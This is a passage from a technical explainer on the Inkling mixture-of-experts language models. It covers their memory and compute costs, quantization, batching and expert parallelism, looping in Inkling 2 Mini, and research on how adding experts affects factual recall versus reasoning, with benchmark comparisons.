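Inkling 2 Small instead has a vision encoder with 292 million parameters, according to Park. Such an encoder is usually a small transformer in which image patches exchange information before they reach the language model. An edge that runs across several patches can then arrive as part of a recognizable shape. The encoder adds only about 0.05% to the total parameter count, so it has little effect on the memory the model needs.

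In the first generation, audio worked in much the same way as images. The software divided a recording into 100-millisecond chunks and measured how much energy each chunk had in 80 frequency bands. It rounded each measurement to one of 256 levels. Each combination of band and level had its own learned vector, and the model added a chunk's 80 vectors into one. A minute of speech became 600 vectors. The lab advised keeping recordings under two minutes for the best results.

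Inkling 2 Small dropped audio input, so developers who work with recordings have to either stay with the first generation or transcribe the recordings with another model first, which loses tone of voice and background sounds.

### Context length

Inkling 2 Small has a context of about 1.05 million tokens at all five hosting companies listed on the price tracker ModelIndex's page *Inkling 2 Small API Pricing & Speed* (2026). The original Inkling has the same limit, exactly 1,048,576 (2²⁰) tokens.

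TrustList's *Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that Tinker, the lab's own platform, offers versions of the model with 64K and 256K tokens of context, and that the lab gives 256K as the context length for the reinforcement learning run. The model therefore learned to carry out long tasks within a quarter of its maximum context.

A model can also accept more text than it can use reliably. vLLM tested the original Inkling by hiding a fact in long filler text and asking for it. A compressed 4-bit version of the model found the fact 99% of the time in contexts of up to 221K tokens, 96% of the time between 294K and 513K, and 81% of the time between 586K and 805K. At 878K it found the fact 71% of the time, compared with 81% for a reference version of the software, though the developers warned that results at such lengths varied from run to run. Finding one planted fact is easier than combining many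 facts from different places. These results are for the older model, and Inkling 2 Small may do better or worse.

### The missing ablations

Raschka objected that the first release included no ablation of the short convolutions, so outsiders couldn't tell how much they contributed to Inkling's quality or to stable training. An ablation would compare the same model trained with and without them. He wanted the same test for the position bias and for an extra normalization step that rescales each token's vector before the first layer. He also asked for speed comparisons under matching conditions with Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.2, two other large open-weight models.

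LMSYS and vLLM compared the speed of different ways of running the same finished model, which doesn't show whether any one component improves it. That would take an ablation, which needs a second model trained without the component. Controlled comparisons by Allen-Zhu and the Kimi Team give some reason to expect that convolutions and attention residuals help, but they used other models. A benefit found in small models or on artificial tasks may shrink in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

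Inkling 2 Small's higher scores can't settle the question either, because its designers changed the residual connections, image input, tokenizer, number of experts and training all at once.

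## Total and active parameters, and what each costs to run

A model's total parameter count determines how much memory it needs, and its active count determines how much arithmetic it does for each token. Memory traffic, the amount of data the chips read from memory as they work, depends on both counts and on how many tokens the hardware processes together.

### Memory and arithmetic

Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Inkling 2 Small has 17B active parameters, so it needs about 34 billion operations per token. Its 594B total parameters take up about 1.19 TB in 16-bit format, which uses two bytes per parameter.

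| | Inkling 2 Small | Inkling | Inkling-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 594B | 975B | 276B |
| Active parameters | 17B | 41B | 12B |
| Active share | 2.9% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| Operations per token | 34 billion | 82 billion | 24 billion |
| Weight memory at 16 bits | 1.19 TB | 1.95 TB | 0.55 TB |
| Weight memory at exactly 4 bits | 0.30 TB | 0.49 TB | 0.14 TB |

Inkling 2 Small needs 39% less memory than the original Inkling and 59% less arithmetic per token. Compared with Inkling-Small, it needs 2.2 times the memory but only 1.4 times the arithmetic per token. The arithmetic for a whole task also depends on how many tokens the model writes. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that Inkling 2 Small writes about four times as many output tokens per task as Inkling-Small (*Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small*, 2026).

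The rule of two operations per parameter leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which grows with the context. In the original Inkling, each of the 64 query heads in a layer does about 4 × 128 operations for every earlier token it covers. Half of them compare the query with the key, and the other half add the value to the weighted average. The 11 global layers together do about 360,000 operations per earlier token. With an 8K context, the total is about 3 billion, which is small next to the 82 billion for the active parameters. With a 256K context, it is about 94 billion, so attention takes more arithmetic than all the active parameters.

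### Four-bit weights and hardware requirements

Quantization, which means storing weights in fewer bits, saves memory but can reduce accuracy. Real 4-bit files are larger than the table's last row suggests. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the formats divide the weights into small groups and store a scaling factor for each group. Engineers also tend to leave the most sensitive parts of the model at 16 bits.

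Routed experts take up most of Inkling-Small's memory. The Hugging Face page *olka-fi/Inkling-Small-MXFP4*, which describes a compressed version made by a user of the site, lists 251B parameters in the routed experts of 39 layers. The user compressed only these. They now take an average of 4.25 bits per weight, including one 8-bit scale for every 32 weights, or 133 GB in total. Everything else, including attention, the shared experts and one more layer of routed experts, stayed at 16 bits and takes 29 GB. The file shrank from 532 GB to 163 GB. The compressed model solved 95.3% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions, but the page gives no 16-bit score for comparison.

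Attention and the shared experts process every token, so errors in them would affect every token. They are also such a small part of the model that compressing them would save little.

For the first generation, the recommended hardware looks like this:

| Model | Weight format | GPU memory needed | Suggested GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 16-bit | 2 TB | 8 B300 or 16 H200 |
| Inkling | 4-bit | 600 GB | 4 B300 or 8 H200 |
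| Inkling-Small | 16-bit | 600 GB | 4 B300 or 8 H200 |
| Inkling-Small | 4-bit | 180 GB | 1 B300 or 2 H200 |

The figures for Inkling come from Hugging Face, and those for Inkling-Small from Thinking Machines Lab's model card. The B300 and H200 are Nvidia data-center GPUs with 288 GB and 141 GB of memory. The suggested sets of GPUs have more memory than the weights need, partly because they also have to hold the KV caches.

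The lab trained Inkling 2 Small in NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, instead of compressing it afterwards. The official file is about 393 GB, according to RigBase, and there is also an 8-bit version. By size alone, the 4-bit file would fit on two B300s or four H200s, with roughly 170 to 180 GB left for caches. So the 4-bit version needs about half as many GPUs as suggested for the original Inkling and about twice as many as Inkling-Small.

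Four-bit weights don't always speed up the arithmetic. The B300 can calculate directly with 4-bit numbers, but on the H200 the software has to expand the weights to 16 bits just before using them, as vLLM's *Inkling Small* explains. Storing the weights in 4 bits still saves memory and memory traffic on the H200.

Hobbyists compress the models much further. Unsloth lists 2-bit versions of Inkling at 325 GB and Inkling-Small at 89 GB. A 1-bit Inkling fits in 290 GB, but Hugging Face reports that it keeps only about 74% of the original's top-1 accuracy, which is based on the model's first choice for the next token.

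### How batching changes memory traffic

A chip has to read each parameter from memory before using it. During decoding, this usually takes far longer than the arithmetic. An H200 can read about 4.8 TB per second and do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At those speeds, when Inkling 2 Small generates text for one user, reading its 17B active parameters at 16 bits (34 GB) would take 7 milliseconds per token, while the 34 billion operations would take about 0.03 milliseconds.

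The remedy is batching, in which a server processes the newest tokens from many users' conversations together at each layer, so that it reads each matrix once for all of them. This works very well in a dense model because every token uses the same matrices. With 32 users, the chip reads the same amount as with one but produces 32 tokens.

In an MoE model, different tokens need different experts, so a larger batch also means more reading. The earlier estimate for the egg problem works for a batch too. If the router chooses 6 of 256 experts uniformly and independently for each token, a batch of *B* tokens uses, on average, a fraction

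1 − (250/256)^*B*

of the experts in a layer. For Inkling 2 Small, with 8 of 384 experts, the fraction is 1 − (376/384)^*B*.

To turn these fractions into memory traffic, we need to know how many of Inkling 2 Small's parameters are in routed experts. The two published counts are enough for an estimate. Let *R* be the parameters in routed experts and *S* those that every token uses. Then

*R* + *S* = 594B and (8/384) *R* + *S* = 17B,

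which gives *R* ≈ 589B and *S* ≈ 5B. The same method gives about 270B routed parameters for Inkling-Small, where the compressed file implies about 257B, so the estimate is slightly high but close enough.

| Tokens in the batch | Experts used, first generation | Experts used, Inkling 2 Small | Parameters read per step, Inkling 2 Small | Parameters read per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 17B | 17B |
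| 8 | 17% | 16% | 96B | 12B |
| 32 | 53% | 49% | 294B | 9.2B |
| 128 | 95% | 93% | 554B | 4.3B |
| 512 | about 100% | about 100% | 594B | 1.2B |

For a batch of 32 tokens, the hardware reads 17 times as many parameters as for one token, so batching cuts the reading per token by less than half. A dense 17B model would read only about 0.5B parameters per token at that batch size. Batching saves an MoE model much more once the batch uses nearly every expert, because additional tokens then require hardly any extra reading.

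As with a single prompt, real batches use somewhat fewer experts than the formula predicts.

To keep its arithmetic units busy, an H200 has to do about 206 operations for each byte it reads. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes and needs two operations per token, so each matrix has to process about 206 tokens each time it is read. A dense model reaches that with a batch of 206 tokens. In Inkling 2 Small, each routed expert processes on average only one token in 48, so the batch needs about 9,900 tokens. The first generation needs about 8,800.

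Few servers reach such numbers in decoding, in part because each user has a separate KV cache and batching can't combine those reads. With 128 conversations at a 64K context, the chips running Inkling must read an extra 410 GB of cache at every step.

Prefill differs from decoding because a single prompt supplies a large batch of tokens. NVIDIA's *Inkling NVFP4*, a guide to running the original Inkling on shared servers, describes a typical workload for AI agents with 64,000 tokens of input and 400 of output per request. The server has already cached the keys and values for 90% of that input during earlier requests. That leaves about 6,400 new input tokens, which is enough to use practically every expert and keep the arithmetic units fairly busy. One of NVIDIA's setups runs prefill and decoding on separate groups of GPUs so that each group can be tuned for its task.

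### Running a sparse model for one user

When serving one user, a sparse model decodes much faster than a dense model of the same total size would. RigBase's fastest result for Inkling 2 Small is 31.6 tokens per second, on a Mac Studio running a roughly 4-bit version that takes up 324 GB. The M3 Ultra chip reads about 819 GB per second from memory, so a dense model of that size, which would have to read all its weights for each token, could produce at most about 2.5 tokens per second.

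Someone who runs the model on their own hardware has to buy enough memory for all 594B parameters but uses only 17B of them at a time. On a shared server, other users' tokens would use the remaining experts, and all the users would split the cost of the memory.

Hugging Face offers Inkling-Small on a server with eight graphics cards for $22 an hour. The server generates about 140 tokens per second for a single user. Running nonstop at that speed, it would produce about 500,000 tokens an hour, at about $44 per million. Each additional user lowers the cost per token, as long as the server produces more tokens in total.

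In another test listed by RigBase, four DGX Sparks, small Nvidia desktop computers with 128 GB of memory each, ran the official 4-bit version of Inkling 2 Small at 30.2 tokens per second for a single request. With 16 simultaneous requests, total output quadrupled to 121 tokens per second, or about 7.6 per request.

This result is better than the reading estimate alone would predict. By the formula, the machines read about ten times as many parameters for 16 tokens as for one, which would raise total output only 1.6 times. Other delays probably slowed the single request. Each DGX Spark reads about 273 GB per second, so four of them could in theory reach nearly 100 tokens per second for one user. They managed less than a third of that, probably because they had to exchange results over a network at every layer. That wait grows little when 16 tokens share it.

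A single user can also create a small batch through speculative decoding. A small add-on to the model drafts the next few tokens, and the full model checks them all in one step and keeps those that match what it would have written. With five tokens drafted per step, the compressed Inkling-Small's maker measured an average yield of 3.64 tokens per step on GSM8K problems, instead of one.

For a sparse model, the gain in speed can be much smaller than you would expect from this number. Checking five drafted tokens means processing six tokens at once. If each token's experts were chosen independently, the six would use about 13% of Inkling-Small's routed experts, compared with 2% for one token. The chip would then read about 40B parameters instead of 12B, or 3.4 times as many, which would cancel most of the benefit. In practice, neighboring tokens share some experts, so the gain is probably larger.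 The same user found that with many simultaneous requests, longer drafts begin to take more time than they save.

Long prompts are also slow on a home machine, because prefill depends more on arithmetic. The Mac processed an 8K prompt at 484 tokens per second, so the user would wait about 17 seconds for the first word. The four DGX Sparks processed a 4K prompt at 1,885 tokens per second.

### Expert parallelism

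A model too large for one GPU has to be divided among several. For the 4-bit version of Inkling-Small, vLLM's guide recommends one B300, two H200s or four H100s. The guide's layouts use tensor parallelism, which cuts every matrix into slices and gives each GPU one slice. All the GPUs work on every token and then add up their partial results. This suits small batches because the GPUs share the reading of each expert equally. With dozens of GPUs, however, the slices become thin and the GPUs spend more time exchanging results.

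Expert parallelism instead puts whole experts on different GPUs. If 32 GPUs serve the original Inkling, each can store 8 of the 256 routed experts in every MoE layer. A common arrangement also gives each GPU its own group of users, along with their KV caches and a copy of the attention matrices. A layer then works as follows:

1. Each GPU runs attention and the router for its own users' tokens.
2. It sends each token's vector to the GPUs that store the chosen experts.
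3. Each GPU runs its experts on all the vectors that have arrived.
4. It sends the outputs back, and the original GPU combines them using the router's weights.

The advantage is that each expert receives tokens from the users of all 32 GPUs. If each GPU serves 256 users, every step handles 8,192 tokens, and each expert gets 192 of them on average, close to the 206 needed to keep an H200's arithmetic units busy. With only 256 users in total, each expert would get an average of 6 tokens.

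Placing experts on different GPUs requires communication between them. A vector in Inkling has 6,144 numbers, or about 12 KB at 16 bits. If all six chosen experts are on other GPUs, a token needs six such transfers out and six back in each MoE layer, or about 9.4 MB per token over the 64 MoE layers. At 100,000 tokens per second, the GPUs would exchange about 940 GB per second in total.

Delay can be a bigger problem than volume. Each MoE layer needs two rounds of exchange, so every token requires 128 rounds, and each has to finish before the next calculation can start. Giving every user 100 tokens per second leaves 10 milliseconds per step, so each round would have to finish in less than 80 microseconds even if the calculations took no time.

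Fast links between GPUs therefore matter a great deal. Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling-Small on Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 systems, which connect 72 GPUs with links much faster than an ordinary data-center network.

DeepSeek used expert parallelism across 320 GPUs for decoding with DeepSeek-V3, and each GPU held one expert per layer. To reduce traffic in training, DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four machines and sent the outgoing vectors in 8-bit form. It also had the GPUs compute on one group of tokens while they transferred another.

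Even with a load-balancing bias, some GPUs can get far more tokens than others, because the users of a service may all write in one language or about one subject. To address this, DeepSeek kept copies of the most heavily used experts on additional GPUs and regularly updated which experts it copied.

### Inkling 2 Mini and the meaning of "active"

For most models, the active count is both the number of different parameters a token uses and the total number of parameter uses. In Inkling 2 Mini the two numbers differ because of looping, which runs the same layers more than once for each token. Each repeat uses the same parameters but starts from the vectors the previous pass produced.

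According to Unsloth, layers 6 to 17 (counting from zero) form the loop. Each extra pass through it reuses about 1B parameters, according to TrustList, so the two extra passes account for the difference between Mini's 3.4B active parameters and its 5.4B weight activations.

Published descriptions give Mini's active parameter count as both 3.4B and 5.4B. Thinking Machines Lab uses 3.4B in the text of its announcement but lists 5.4B as "activated" in the comparison table. Ollama, a program for running models at home, labels the model "a5b", for about 5B active. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) also gives 5.4B but adds that a text token uses only 3.1B distinct weights. The gap between 3.1B and 3.4B is probably the image encoder, which text tokens don't need. Unsloth lists the encoder as a separate 16-bit file of 639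 MB, or about 0.3B parameters.

The memory needed for the weights depends on the total of 26.4B parameters, and looping adds nothing to it. The arithmetic for each token depends on the 5.4B parameter activations, so a token takes about 10.8 billion operations rather than 6.8 billion.

Memory traffic also scales with the larger number. The looped layers use about 1B parameters per pass, or 2 GB at 16 bits, which is far too much to fit in the small, fast memory inside a chip, so the chip has to read them again from main memory on every pass. Thinking Machines Lab counts these repeated reads when it estimates Mini's maximum speed on a machine that reads 614 GB per second. With 5.4B activations at 16 bits, the limit is about 57 tokens per second. Using 3.4B would overestimate it at 90.

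A token may use more than 3.4B different parameters over the three passes. Its vector has changed by the second pass, so the router may choose different experts if it scores them again. The number of activations would still be 5.4B.

Looping saves storage. A model with 48 separate layers, one for each of Mini's layer passes, would do the same arithmetic per token but have roughly twice as many parameters to store. This trade makes sense for a laptop, which has little memory and usually one user. Inkling 2 Small makes nearly the opposite trade, storing 35 parameters for every one it uses on a token. Mini stores about five for every one, counted by weight activations.

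According to TrustList, the lab lists a single DGX Spark or an Apple computer with at least 32 GB of memory as sufficient for Mini. In *Getting 101 tok/s from Inkling 2 Mini in vLLM on one GB10*, Anand D N (2026) tuned the model on the chip used in the DGX Spark and reached 101 tokens per second for one request. Memory traffic alone would limit Mini, a 20 GB file, to about 67 tokens per second on that chip, but the setup used speculative decoding, which can produce several tokens per read from memory. With four simultaneous requests, the total rose to 196 tokens per second, or 49 for each.

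## What a larger, sparser model gains in knowledge and reasoning

The case for Inkling 2 Small's sparse design is that a model with more experts performs better for the same computation per token. Controlled studies mostly support this, but the benefit depends on the task. Adding experts improves factual recall fairly reliably, while its effect on reasoning depends on the amount of training data and active computation.

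### The case for adding experts

*Slicing and Dicing* (2026), a study of how to configure MoE layers, confirms that extra experts use more memory but almost no extra computation. Researchers usually measure the benefit of adding them by the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. For a single token, the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a model gives "31" a probability of 0.5 in the answer to the egg problem, the loss on that token is 0.69. At a probability of 0.8, it is 0.22.

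A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts the loss from a model's size and training data. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) uses one that also includes sparsity:

*L* = *a*/*N*^α + *b*/*D*^β + *c*/(1 − *S*)^λ + *j*/((1 − *S*)^δ *N*^γ) + *e*.

Here *N* is the total number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *S* is the sparsity, which is zero for a dense model. The other letters are fitted constants. The loss falls as *N* and *D* grow, but never below a floor. The two terms containing 1 − *S* let sparsity affect the loss differently in small and large models.

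The researchers left their largest models out of the fit to check whether the formula predicted them. They then worked out the best model for each of five training budgets. At every budget, higher sparsity lowered the best achievable loss, and the best model had more total parameters but fewer active ones.

Fewer active parameters leave room for more data. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so

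training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Pretraining the original Inkling, with 41B active parameters and 45 trillion tokens, took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The same budget would train a model with 17B active parameters on about 109 trillion tokens. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) reports that, for a fixed budget, the optimal number of training tokens per active parameter increases with the number of experts.

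*Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) makes the stronger claim that an MoE model can beat a dense model with the same total parameters and training compute, even though the dense model uses every parameter on every token. The MoE model can do this by training on more data. If it needs a fifth of the computation per token, it can train on five times as many tokens. That advantage depends on having enough good training data, and a lab that has already used its best text would have to repeat it or use lower-quality text.

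### Why facts and reasoning respond differently

The loss averages over every kind of text, so we can't tell from a lower loss which abilities improved. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) tested recall and reasoning separately.

The researchers trained 16-layer MoE models on the same 125 billion tokens, mostly web pages, mathematics and scientific text. The models had 8 to 256 experts per layer, used 2 to 16 of them per token, and came in three widths, with vectors of 512, 1,024 or 2,048 numbers. The researchers tested recall with TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. HellaSwag also requires some common sense, so it is a less pure test of memory. They tested reasoning with the math problems in GSM8K and altered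 versions of them in GSM-Plus.

Adding experts while keeping everything else the same steadily lowered the training loss and improved results on TriviaQA and HellaSwag. Math results improved only up to a point, then got worse even as the loss kept falling. Models with more active parameters reached a higher peak on math.

A second comparison used models with the same number of active parameters but different fractions of experts in use. The sparser models always did better on the recall tests. On math, they did better when the number of active parameters was small, but the denser models did better when it was larger. The researchers found the same reversal in a separate set of models trained mainly on Python code and tested on short programming problems.

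The best math results came at about 20 training tokens per total parameter. For 125 billion tokens, that is a model of about 6B parameters, or roughly 60 experts per layer at a width of 1,024. If each token uses two experts and the load is even, each expert trains on about 4 billion tokens. With 256 experts, each trains on only about 1 billion. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that reasoning suffers because each expert trains on too little data. Recall still benefits because more experts can store more facts.

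They also tested whether later steps could recover the lost performance. First, they had each model answer every GSM8K problem 128 times and scored its most frequent answer. Separately, they trained the models further on GSM8K problems with reinforcement learning. Both methods raised scores overall, but the models with too many experts still lagged behind. For a model with an effort setting, this suggests that more reasoning at the time of use can't fully make up for a poor choice of sparsity. However, the study's reinforcement learning used a single set of math problems, while Inkling 2 Small's run was far larger and more varied.

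The Inkling models are hard to place on these curves. Thinking Machines Lab trained the original Inkling on about 46 tokens per total parameter, more than twice the ratio at which reasoning peaked in the study, so by that measure it had plenty of data for its size. Inkling 2 Small would need about 12 trillion tokens to reach 20 tokens per total parameter. Nakamura and colleagues expect that more data would make sparser models a better choice, even for reasoning.

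In the same study, however, the best models for math became denser as the number of active parameters grew, and Inkling 2 Small activates far more parameters than the models tested. Those models are too small to show which of the two opposing effects is stronger at 594B parameters.

JetBrains, which makes programming software, faced the same trade-off while designing a 12B coding model. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team fixed the number of experts at 64, because more would not fit in one GPU's memory, and then varied how many each token used. The model responded about 1.5 times as fast with two active experts as with eight, but models with more active experts gave better answers, and the team chose eight. Using two experts instead of eight also reduces the computation per token, so this result shows only that more computation per token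 improves answers. It doesn't contradict the finding that adding experts helps when the computation per token stays the same.

*Mixture of Parrots* (2025), an earlier paper by Jelassi and colleagues that Nakamura and colleagues cite, also found that adding experts improves memorization more than reasoning, and offered a theoretical explanation. A model can't work out a person's birthplace from other facts, for instance, so it has to store it in its parameters. Subtraction is a procedure, so a model can use the same parameters to subtract eggs, money or days.

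### The square-root rule

People who compare models often want a single number for size. A common rule of thumb is that an MoE model performs about as well as a dense model with

√(total parameters × active parameters)

parameters. This gives about 100B for Inkling 2 Small, 200B for Inkling and 58B for Inkling-Small.

The rule sensibly places an MoE model between its active and total parameter counts. It also builds in diminishing returns, since quadrupling the total while keeping the active count fixed only doubles the result. But it is a rough summary, and the research gives several reasons not to rely on it.

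The rule's estimate can be well off even for a model's general performance. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* cites a test by Tian and colleagues (2025) of a model with 17.5B total and 0.85B active parameters. Under the rule, the model should match a 3.9B dense model, but it matched a 6.1B one while using less than a seventh of the compute.

A more flexible version of the rule would be

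total^*w* × active^(1 − *w*),

where *w* = 0.5 gives the usual square root. To get 6.1B in this case, *w* has to be about 0.65. With that value, the estimate for Inkling 2 Small rises from 100B to about 170B. A single case isn't enough to settle on a new exponent, but it shows how much the answer depends on the one chosen.

The rule also doesn't account for training. Tian and colleagues found that MoE models' advantage over dense ones grew with the training budget, so two models with the same parameter counts could have different dense equivalents. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* concludes that an MoE model can match a dense model of the same total size if the compute it saves per token is used to train it on more tokens. The rule implies that it can't, because the square root is always below the total count.

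The biggest problem with equating Inkling 2 Small to a dense 100B model is that one number has to describe both recall and reasoning. If recall depends mainly on total parameters, Inkling 2 Small should have better recall than a typical dense 100B model. Its reasoning could be better or worse, depending on how the lab trained it.

The rule predicts that the original Inkling will be the strongest of the three large Inkling models. Its equivalent dense model is 3.5 times the size of Inkling-Small's and twice the size of Inkling 2 Small's. Changing the exponent wouldn't change the order, because Inkling has more total and more active parameters than the other two.

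### Recall and reasoning in the first generation

Inkling does lead Inkling-Small on factual recall, as its larger size would suggest. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions with a single correct answer, Inkling scored 43.9% and Inkling-Small 20.6%, according to Thinking Machines Lab's model card for the smaller model.

The smaller model scored slightly higher than Inkling on most reasoning tests. It scored 89.5% against Inkling's 87.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 8.3% against 5.4% on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems. On the abstract visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, it scored 40.1% against 36.5%. Inkling scored slightly higher on the 2026 AIME, a high-school math competition, with 97.1% against 95.5%.

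The model card also gives results for other open-weight models. The table compares their scores on SimpleQA Verified with their scores on the February 2026 problems of the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT).

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Square-root rule | SimpleQA Verified | HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | 230B | 10B | 48B | 13.5% | 71.2% |
| Inkling-Small | 276B | 12B | 58B | 20.6% | 90.2% |
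| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284B | 13B | 61B | 34.1% | 93.9% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 310B | 15B | 68B | 16.1% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397B | 17B | 82B | 26.0% | 87.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550B | 55B | 174B | 32.4% | 78.8% |
| Inkling | 975B | 41B | 200B | 43.9% | 86.3% |

Recall tends to rise with total parameters. Nemotron 3 Ultra has more active parameters than Inkling but a little over half the total, and it scores 11.5 points lower on recall. The trend is loose, though. DeepSeek V4 Flash is barely larger than Inkling-Small but scores 13.5 points higher, so training data and methods also affect recall.

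The math scores show no such pattern. DeepSeek V4 Flash scores highest, though the square-root rule equates it with a dense model of only 61B, while Nemotron 3 Ultra, equivalent to 174B, scores second-lowest. Different labs trained these models in different ways, and those differences seem to matter more for math than size does within this range.

Inkling and Inkling-Small come from the same lab and have similar architectures, but differences in their training make it hard to isolate the effect of size. Thinking Machines Lab began training Inkling-Small later, with a different mix of pretraining data and a changed training recipe. It then trained an early version partly by on-policy distillation, in which the smaller model writes its own answers and training moves its token choices closer to those the larger model, Inkling, would have made. After that, the lab gave Inkling-Small two more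 weeks of reinforcement learning on coding tasks.

Some of Inkling-Small's reasoning ability may therefore come from the larger Inkling. Distillation from Inkling did much less to close the gap in recall. The smaller model may have less capacity to store facts, but the gap could also remain because distillation covers only the prompts a lab chooses, and no practical set of prompts would cover every fact Inkling had stored.

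Comparing the two models also doesn't show the effect of sparsity, because they are almost equally sparse. Inkling has about 3.5 times as many parameters, both total and active, so its better recall could come from either increase or both.

The gap in recall on SimpleQA matters less in the many uses where a model can look facts up. On BrowseComp, which requires finding obscure information on the web, Inkling-Small scored 77.4% and Inkling 77.1%.

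### More computation with the same parameters

Thinking Machines Lab experimented with looping on its research model, which has an adjustable number of loops. The experiment helps separate the effects of computation and storage, because each extra loop adds computation but no parameters, while adding experts does the reverse.

Extra passes improved reasoning. On a test of serial reasoning, in which each step depends on the one before, the score kept rising up to ten passes, twice as many as the lab used in training. More passes also improved results on two long-context tests. In GraphWalks BFS, the model gets a long list of links and has to find the points connected to a given starting point. In MRCR v2, it has to pick the right one of several similar passages in a long conversation.

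The lab found that extra passes did not improve recall on AA-Omniscience or SimpleQA Verified, which ask about facts in text, or on SimpleVQA or WorldVQA, which test knowledge about images. It concluded that how much a model knows depends mostly on its total parameter count.

This is better evidence than a comparison of Inkling with Inkling-Small, because every test uses the same trained model and only the number of passes changes. It directly shows that more computation doesn't add facts to a model. The lab's conclusion about total parameters goes beyond this result, because the experiment never varied them. Support for that conclusion comes from studies such as that of Nakamura and colleagues, in which recall kept improving as the number of experts grew.

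The results also need some care when applied to MoE models. An extra pass lets the model build on its earlier results, but experts in the same layer run in parallel, so activating more of them doesn't let any expert use another's output. Serial reasoning should therefore benefit more from extra passes than from more active experts. A written chain of thought also adds sequential steps, which is why reasoning effort can help with a math problem but helps much less with a question that depends on a fact the model never stored.

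The lab reports that Inkling 2 Mini, despite its looping, scores about the same on AA-Omniscience as other models of its size, and that it makes up for missing knowledge by using search and other tools well.

### What changed on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, a test from Artificial Analysis, measures a model's factual knowledge and what it does when it doesn't know the answer. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly, so a model can lower it by declining to answer. The overall index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

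Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026) reports an accuracy of 40% for the original Inkling and 31% for Inkling-Small. The smaller model had a slightly lower hallucination rate, 57% against 63%, but gave more wrong answers than correct ones. Its index was −9, compared with 2 for Inkling.

In November, Artificial Analysis tested Inkling 2 Small on a newer version of the test, v1.1, and compared it with Inkling-Small.

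| | Inkling-Small | Inkling 2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 32% | 34% |
| Questions attempted | 77% | 53% |
| Hallucination rate | 61% | 27% |
| Wrong answers per 100 questions | about 41 | about 18 |
| Index | −9 | 16 |

The number of wrong answers per 100 questions follows from the other figures. For example, Inkling 2 Small failed to give a correct answer to 66 questions in 100, and 27% of 66 is about 18 wrong answers.

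The index rose by 25 points, but only 2 of them came from more correct answers. The rest came from about 23 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, close to the drop of 24 in questions attempted. So the new model seems to have only slightly more knowledge than Inkling-Small and to be much better at declining questions it can't answer.

This is still an improvement. Inkling 2 Small got 34 answers right in 53 attempts, while Inkling-Small got 32 right in 77. If Inkling-Small had skipped questions at random to get down to 53 attempts, it would have gotten only about 22 right. When Inkling 2 Small answers, it is right about 64% of the time, compared with 42% for Inkling-Small. For someone who can't easily check the answers, this may matter more than a few extra points of accuracy.

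A gain of 2 points looks small for a model with more than twice the total parameters. In July, Inkling, with 975B parameters, scored 9 points higher than Inkling-Small, with 276B. On a logarithmic scale, 594B is about 60% of the way between those two sizes, which would suggest a gain of 5 or 6 points. But two models are weak evidence for a trend, and the two versions of the test may differ a little.

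Caution also lowers accuracy, because a model that declines more questions loses some it would have gotten right by guessing or from a vague association. Inkling 2 Small may therefore have stored more facts than its 34% accuracy suggests. A tester could check this by requiring both models to answer every question and comparing the results.

### Why the generations can't isolate sparsity

Reasoning improved much more than recall. In the same comparison, Inkling 2 Small scored 56% on CritPt v2, a newer version of the physics test, while Inkling-Small scored 34%. On HLE-Diamond, a set of difficult questions from many academic fields, the score rose from 12% to 29%.

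It would be a mistake to credit these gains to the sparser design, because other changes could also have improved reasoning, even without more experts. Thinking Machines Lab credits the whole training process. The new model also does far more computation on each problem, since it has more active parameters than Inkling-Small and writes much longer outputs.

The earlier estimate of routed parameters implies that nearly all the growth from Inkling-Small to Inkling 2 Small is in routed experts. Controlled studies link additional experts most consistently to better recall.

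Accuracy on AA-Omniscience, which tests recall, rose by 2 points, while the physics score rose by 22. This pattern fits better with training and longer reasoning causing most of the improvement, since greater sparsity should have helped recall at least as much as reasoning. However, the two tests are not on a common scale, and accuracy may understate the new model's knowledge because the model is more cautious. The extra experts may still have helped. Testing a version of Inkling 2 Small with fewer experts, trained on the same data in the same way, would show how much.

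## How reasoning effort is trained, set and measured

A user can't change how many experts an Inkling model runs for each token, but can use an effort setting to influence how many tokens it writes before it answers. Many current models have a similar setting. According to Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models come in three sizes with roughly five or six effort levels each. Inkling's setting is a number on a continuous scale. Such a number has a useful effect only if the model was trained with it, so Thinking Machines Lab included it in the reinforcement learning stage.

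### Charging for tokens during training

In a basic form of reinforcement learning for reasoning, the reward depends only on the final answer and its format. A correct answer to the egg problem gets the same reward whether it takes 30 tokens or 3,000. If longer reasoning produces correct answers even slightly more often, training makes the model reason longer, because nothing in the reward favors shorter reasoning.

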